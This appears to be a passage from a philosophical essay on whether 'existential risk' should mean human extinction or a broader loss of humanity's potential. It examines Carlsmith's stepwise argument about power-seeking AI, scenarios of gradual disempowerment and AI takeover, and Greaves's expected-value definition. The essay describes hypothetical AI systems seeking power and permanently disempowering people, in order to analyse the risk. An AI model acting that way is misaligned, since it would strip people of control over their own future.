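The narrow reading does the most damage to the argument from power-seeking AI, one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works (65 per cent).
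2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
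6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The six original numbers multiply to about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The first five alone give 5.4 per cent, so nearly all the doubt is about whether people will lose power. Carlsmith treats the last step, from losing power to existential catastrophe, as close to certain because he follows Ord in defining such a catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. He mentions extinction as one way an AI might disempower people, but says it might also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

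If "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, the sixth claim would be that people who have permanently lost power are extinct. That is false, since people can lose all their power and live. The argument would need an added prediction that the AI systems go on to kill everyone. Replacing Carlsmith's 95 per cent with Greenblatt's 25 lowers the result from about 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. This is only an illustration, since it mixes two people's guesses, but the change in definition alone lowers the estimate by almost three quarters.

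Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make this mistake about Carlsmith in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They write that he gives no definition of existential risk and describe his scenarios as "ultimately leading to human extinction". But he defines existential catastrophe in the first sentence of his introduction, and his conclusion is about disempowerment. Swoboda and colleagues know Ord's broader sense but choose the narrow one because they say current discussion is mostly about extinction. Misreading Carlsmith makes that discussion look more focused on extinction than it is.

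Even summaries that keep the argument's structure can blur its conclusion. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours asks whether AI could really cause human extinction, then answers with an argument that AI systems could disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, states Carlsmith's last claim correctly, but describes those who deny it as thinking that "a future without humanity" would not be catastrophic. Someone could also deny the claim because they expect humanity to survive and live well under AI rule.

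Thorstad's main objection, however, applies under either definition. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but argues that this doesn't mean it would pursue power regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. If he is right that the usual arguments give no good reason to expect this behavior from AI systems, they fail to support a permanent takeover as well as extinction. The difficulty of killing eight billion people is an objection only to the extinction claim, so a critic of the broad claim needs an objection like Thorstad's.

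### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's argument still involves AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI seizing it. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't, and institutions will have less and less reason to look after human interests.

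People also can't count on one institution to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would have money, but they would depend entirely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to citizens because they don't need to tax them.

In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today and still vote, while AI systems make nearly all the decisions that matter. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, but they also count the milder version as an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life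 never falls below its present level. Someone using the narrow reading would see an existential risk only if the process eventually kills everyone, and so would miss the milder version.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges accounts of gradual disempowerment on other grounds, objecting that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Such accounts also need an explanation of why people would never manage to reverse the process.

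In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out what two routes to existential catastrophe would have to involve. On the first, AI contributes to a disaster, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail and humanity cannot recover. On the second, which need not include a disaster, people hand over important decisions, gradually lose meaningful influence and finally lose any realistic way to get it back. They also say that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many different places and some might adapt even to an unprecedented catastrophe. Evidence that AI could do terrible damage is not yet evidence that it could kill everyone or permanently disempower the survivors.

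### What people would work on

Someone who worries only about extinction will favour measures that keep some people alive. Vermeer recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better pandemic monitoring. The last three would make extinction less likely from almost any cause, but would do little to stop a small group from using AI to rule forever.

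At the February 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 specialists who responded to a survey wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This was the survey's strongest agreement about where resources should go. The average answer leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by AI systems themselves. Several popular memos at the event argued for more attention to human takeovers, which may partly explain the result. Respondents were also judging where extra effort would help most, so the result doesn't mean they thought a human takeover was more likely. Under the narrow reading, a permanent authoritarian state that kept its subjects alive would not be an existential risk, so the group's clearest priority would fall outside its field.

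### Errors in the other direction

People who know the broad definition can also misuse it. Quoting a broad estimate as the chance that everyone will die, as happened with Ord's one in six, invites poor rebuttals. For example, a critic might use RAND's findings on extinction to dismiss Christiano's 46 per cent, although more than half of that figure covers outcomes in which most people don't die.

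A different mistake is to assume that every loss of human control is an existential catastrophe. According to Thorstad, Bales (2024) distinguishes three senses of human disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and argues that many cases would fall well short of existential catastrophe. A company that lets an AI run its warehouses gives up some control but can take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, so long as people can still change or end the arrangement.

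Carlsmith leaves a 5 per cent chance that a permanent loss of control would not destroy most of the future's value, since the AI systems might turn out to have good values or lives worth living. He also limits his argument to losses of power that people did not intend. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right choice, provided that people make it deliberately and understand what they are doing. One respondent to the summit survey similarly did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands over control to successors who keep many of its values.

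## Whether the term should be kept for extinction alone

Most of these misquotations would disappear if "existential risk" had only one meaning, and extinction is the simplest one to choose. Congress chose it in 2022. Some philosophers and risk researchers who know the broad definition well still think it is a poor basis for research, so the case for the narrow meaning doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

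### The word itself

A permanent dictatorship might keep everyone alive, so "existential" seems the wrong word for it. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection, because many of the cases under the broad definition "are not obviously about the existence of anything". She replies that the objection is a reason to rename the broad concept, but people would still need to say what it covers.

Greaves also suggests that something does stop existing in these cases, namely humanity's flourishing future. That reply is weaker, because almost any loss can be described as something ceasing to exist, even a cancelled holiday. She keeps the word mainly for continuity with what others have written.

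### What can be checked

Extinction has a clear test, which is whether anyone is alive, but lost potential does not. Ord deliberately left open how much potential humanity must lose for a catastrophe to count as existential, and exactly how the futures available to us determine our potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, list what a risk assessor would need to know: how severe the loss must be, how likely it must be to last forever, and how probable the event must be before it counts. Without these answers, two teams could agree on every fact about a regime and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the broad definitions are unfit for rigorous risk assessment.

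However, the test for extinction is not entirely clear, because someone has to decide whose extinction counts. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways and have no clear agreement on its meaning. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Bostrom's sense of "humanity" can include machines, so two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is trying to replace it with something else.

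### Whose idea of potential

The most serious objection, made by Cremer and Kemp, is that the broad definition rests on three value-laden views, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanists value exploring posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, which favours a future with vast numbers of happy people. Strong longtermists hold that, for at least some decisions, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Someone who accepts all three will see an enormous loss in futures that other people would consider quite good.

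Cremer and Kemp think few people accept all three. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. These figures suggest the views are uncommon, but they don't show what most people want from the distant future. Cremer and Kemp call for much more research on that.

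Torres goes further in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, a conversation with the writer R. U. Sirius, saying that existential risk originally meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization". Bostrom's 2002 paper supports only part of this. His definition doesn't mention posthumanity, and his "whimpers" happen after a posthuman civilization already exists. But Torres is right about "crunches", which include a peaceful world that never becomes posthuman.

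Cremer and Kemp object that the broader definition puts a billion years of sustainable and fair life in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. They are right that it does. The definition doesn't imply that the two are equally bad, but it does class both as disasters on the largest scale, and many people would not describe the first that way.

Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is "desirable". He considered a definition in which a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. Under that definition, even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died before it arrived. He left unresolved whether to define "desirable" this way.

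In 2013 he conceded that two of his four classes, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, depend on value judgements. People who don't share an ideal can still agree about particular outcomes. Most moral views would condemn a future in which a miserable remnant of humanity lives on in a wrecked ecosystem, whatever they imply about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp similarly propose starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

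Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He wants us to reduce existential risk first and then take a long time to decide together what kind of future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't know whether we are safe until we know what counts as a threat. For example, a transhumanist might think that slowing technology down would destroy our potential, while someone else might think it would protect it. Their objection is strong in cases like this one but much weaker for an asteroid strike, which would rule out almost every future that anyone wants.

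The narrow reading also depends on value judgments. Scientists need no ethical theory to estimate the chance that everyone will die, but calling that outcome a catastrophe requires one. Bostrom acknowledged that his class of bangs assumes it is not worse to be alive. Some people deny that early extinction would be enormously bad, because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness or because they think humans do too much harm to other animals. Torres holds that extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out causes suffering or cuts lives short. If everyone freely chose not to have children, Torres would see nothing bad in the disappearance of our species.

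Greaves points out that people with such views may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. If the term meant only extinction, it would cover an outcome they may not mind and exclude one they fear.

### What a definition by extinction leaves out

Greaves begins her survey of possible definitions with human extinction, and finds that this definition needs several qualifications. Like Bostrom, she counts only premature extinction and makes an exception for cases where humanity leaves worthy successors. She adds that an empty Earth would not matter if everyone had moved to comfortable settlements elsewhere.

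*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) had already illustrated the difficulty about successors with two stories. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but nothing has gone wrong. In the other, the uploaded mind of a religious extremist copies itself, becomes superintelligent and destroys humanity. The copies then settle space and live happily. A definition based on the extinction of our species wrongly includes the first story, while Bostrom's seems to exclude the second, since intelligent life from Earth survives and flourishes.

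Torres tentatively proposed defining the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the expected answer in both stories, but only by making the definition depend on our values.

Even a corrected definition of extinction leaves out unrecoverable collapse and permanent totalitarian rule, which worry Greaves for much the same reason as extinction does. If extinction is so bad because a good future is lost, these outcomes could be about as bad. Someone who cares above all that human beings continue to exist has more reason to treat extinction as a separate category.

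### Measuring the loss

Greaves develops the proposal by Cotton-Barratt and Ord to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value. Her version uses extinction as a yardstick. An event counts if

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly).

Here α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

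Suppose painless extinction is worth 0, and humanity has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0. The expected value is then 60. In the invented cases below, escape from a dictatorship restores the expected value to 60, and life under the dictatorship is worth 0 unless the table lists another value.

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential catastrophe? |
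|---|---|---|---|
| A war cuts the chance of the good future to 45% | 45 | 25% | No |
| A dictatorship takes over, with a 30% chance of escape | 18 | 70% | Only if α is 50% |
| A dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of escape | 0.6 | 99% | Yes |
| The same, but life under the regime is worth −20 | −19.2 | 132% | Yes |

None of these cases involves extinction, but the last is worse than extinction, which would lose exactly 100 per cent. The second case shows that the threshold problem remains. Greaves accepts this because she thinks the concept is vague and its definition should be equally vague.

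Greaves's own example, the dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape, shows how this approach can differ from a definition by lost potential. If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, the takeover destroys none of it, because people might escape and reach the future worth 100, though that is now less likely. Potential could instead mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could, but many catastrophes are frightening because we don't expect people to act that way. Greaves concludes that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value.

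The two approaches can also differ on permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all tortured without relief, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, but Bostrom's definition would exclude the case because the damage isn't permanent. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and says that anyone who wants to exclude it can require that the loss be permanent.

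Another difficulty is whose probabilities to use. Suppose a regime has used AI to make its rule unbreakable, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they learn the truth, their estimate of the future will collapse, although the damage happened at the takeover. Greaves would rather not count the discovery as a second catastrophe, so she proposes judging an event by what it would cause, not by what it would be evidence of. The discovery doesn't count under this test because it only reveals that the regime can't be overthrown.

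None of this answers the objection about values. "Value" in these formulas means whatever we care about, so people with different ideals will put different numbers in the table. Using the definition does at least require them to state what they think would be lost.

### Futures that are only somewhat worse

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, accepts that an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, but questions why people who care about the long-term future should consider only drastic losses. It challenges Bostrom's rule of thumb that people trying to do the most good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The paper cites several essays that the philosopher William MacAskill published in August 2025, including *Better Futures*.

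The paper tests this rule with an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Bostrom's rule favours the world government, even though it is the worse choice.

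The rule would be safer if nearly all likely futures were either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between the two. The Forethought paper argues that they probably do, partly because groups with different values may end up controlling different parts of space. It proposes prioritising "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Examples include the rights of digital minds and the institutions in place when AI transforms society.

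If this is right, the broad definition is too narrow as a guide to what matters, and the extinction-only definition is even narrower. But the argument gives some support to people who want a clear boundary. If losses come in every size, any line between "drastic" and "not drastic" is partly arbitrary, whereas the line between some survivors and none is not.

### Saying "extinction risk"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the simple definition too, calling extinction a natural and easily understood place to draw the line. But they point out that extinction already has a name everyone understands, while "existential risk" is jargon, so they advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper on what might cause extinction and how likely it is, follows this practice and treats existential risk as a separate, closely related term.

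Cremer and Kemp want to separate the research as well as the terms. Some researchers would study how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, while others would study how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are desirable. A biologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without first deciding how much unborn generations matter. Greaves suggests a similar division of labour. The broad concept would help people choose which events to investigate, such as a regime using AI to make itself permanent, and scientists would then study those events in less value-laden terms.

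This seems better than redefining "existential risk". It gives researchers a clear term for extinction and keeps a name for the other outcomes, which would otherwise need a new one. It would also keep two decades of earlier writing intelligible, though authors who use the broad term for a general audience would still have to explain it.
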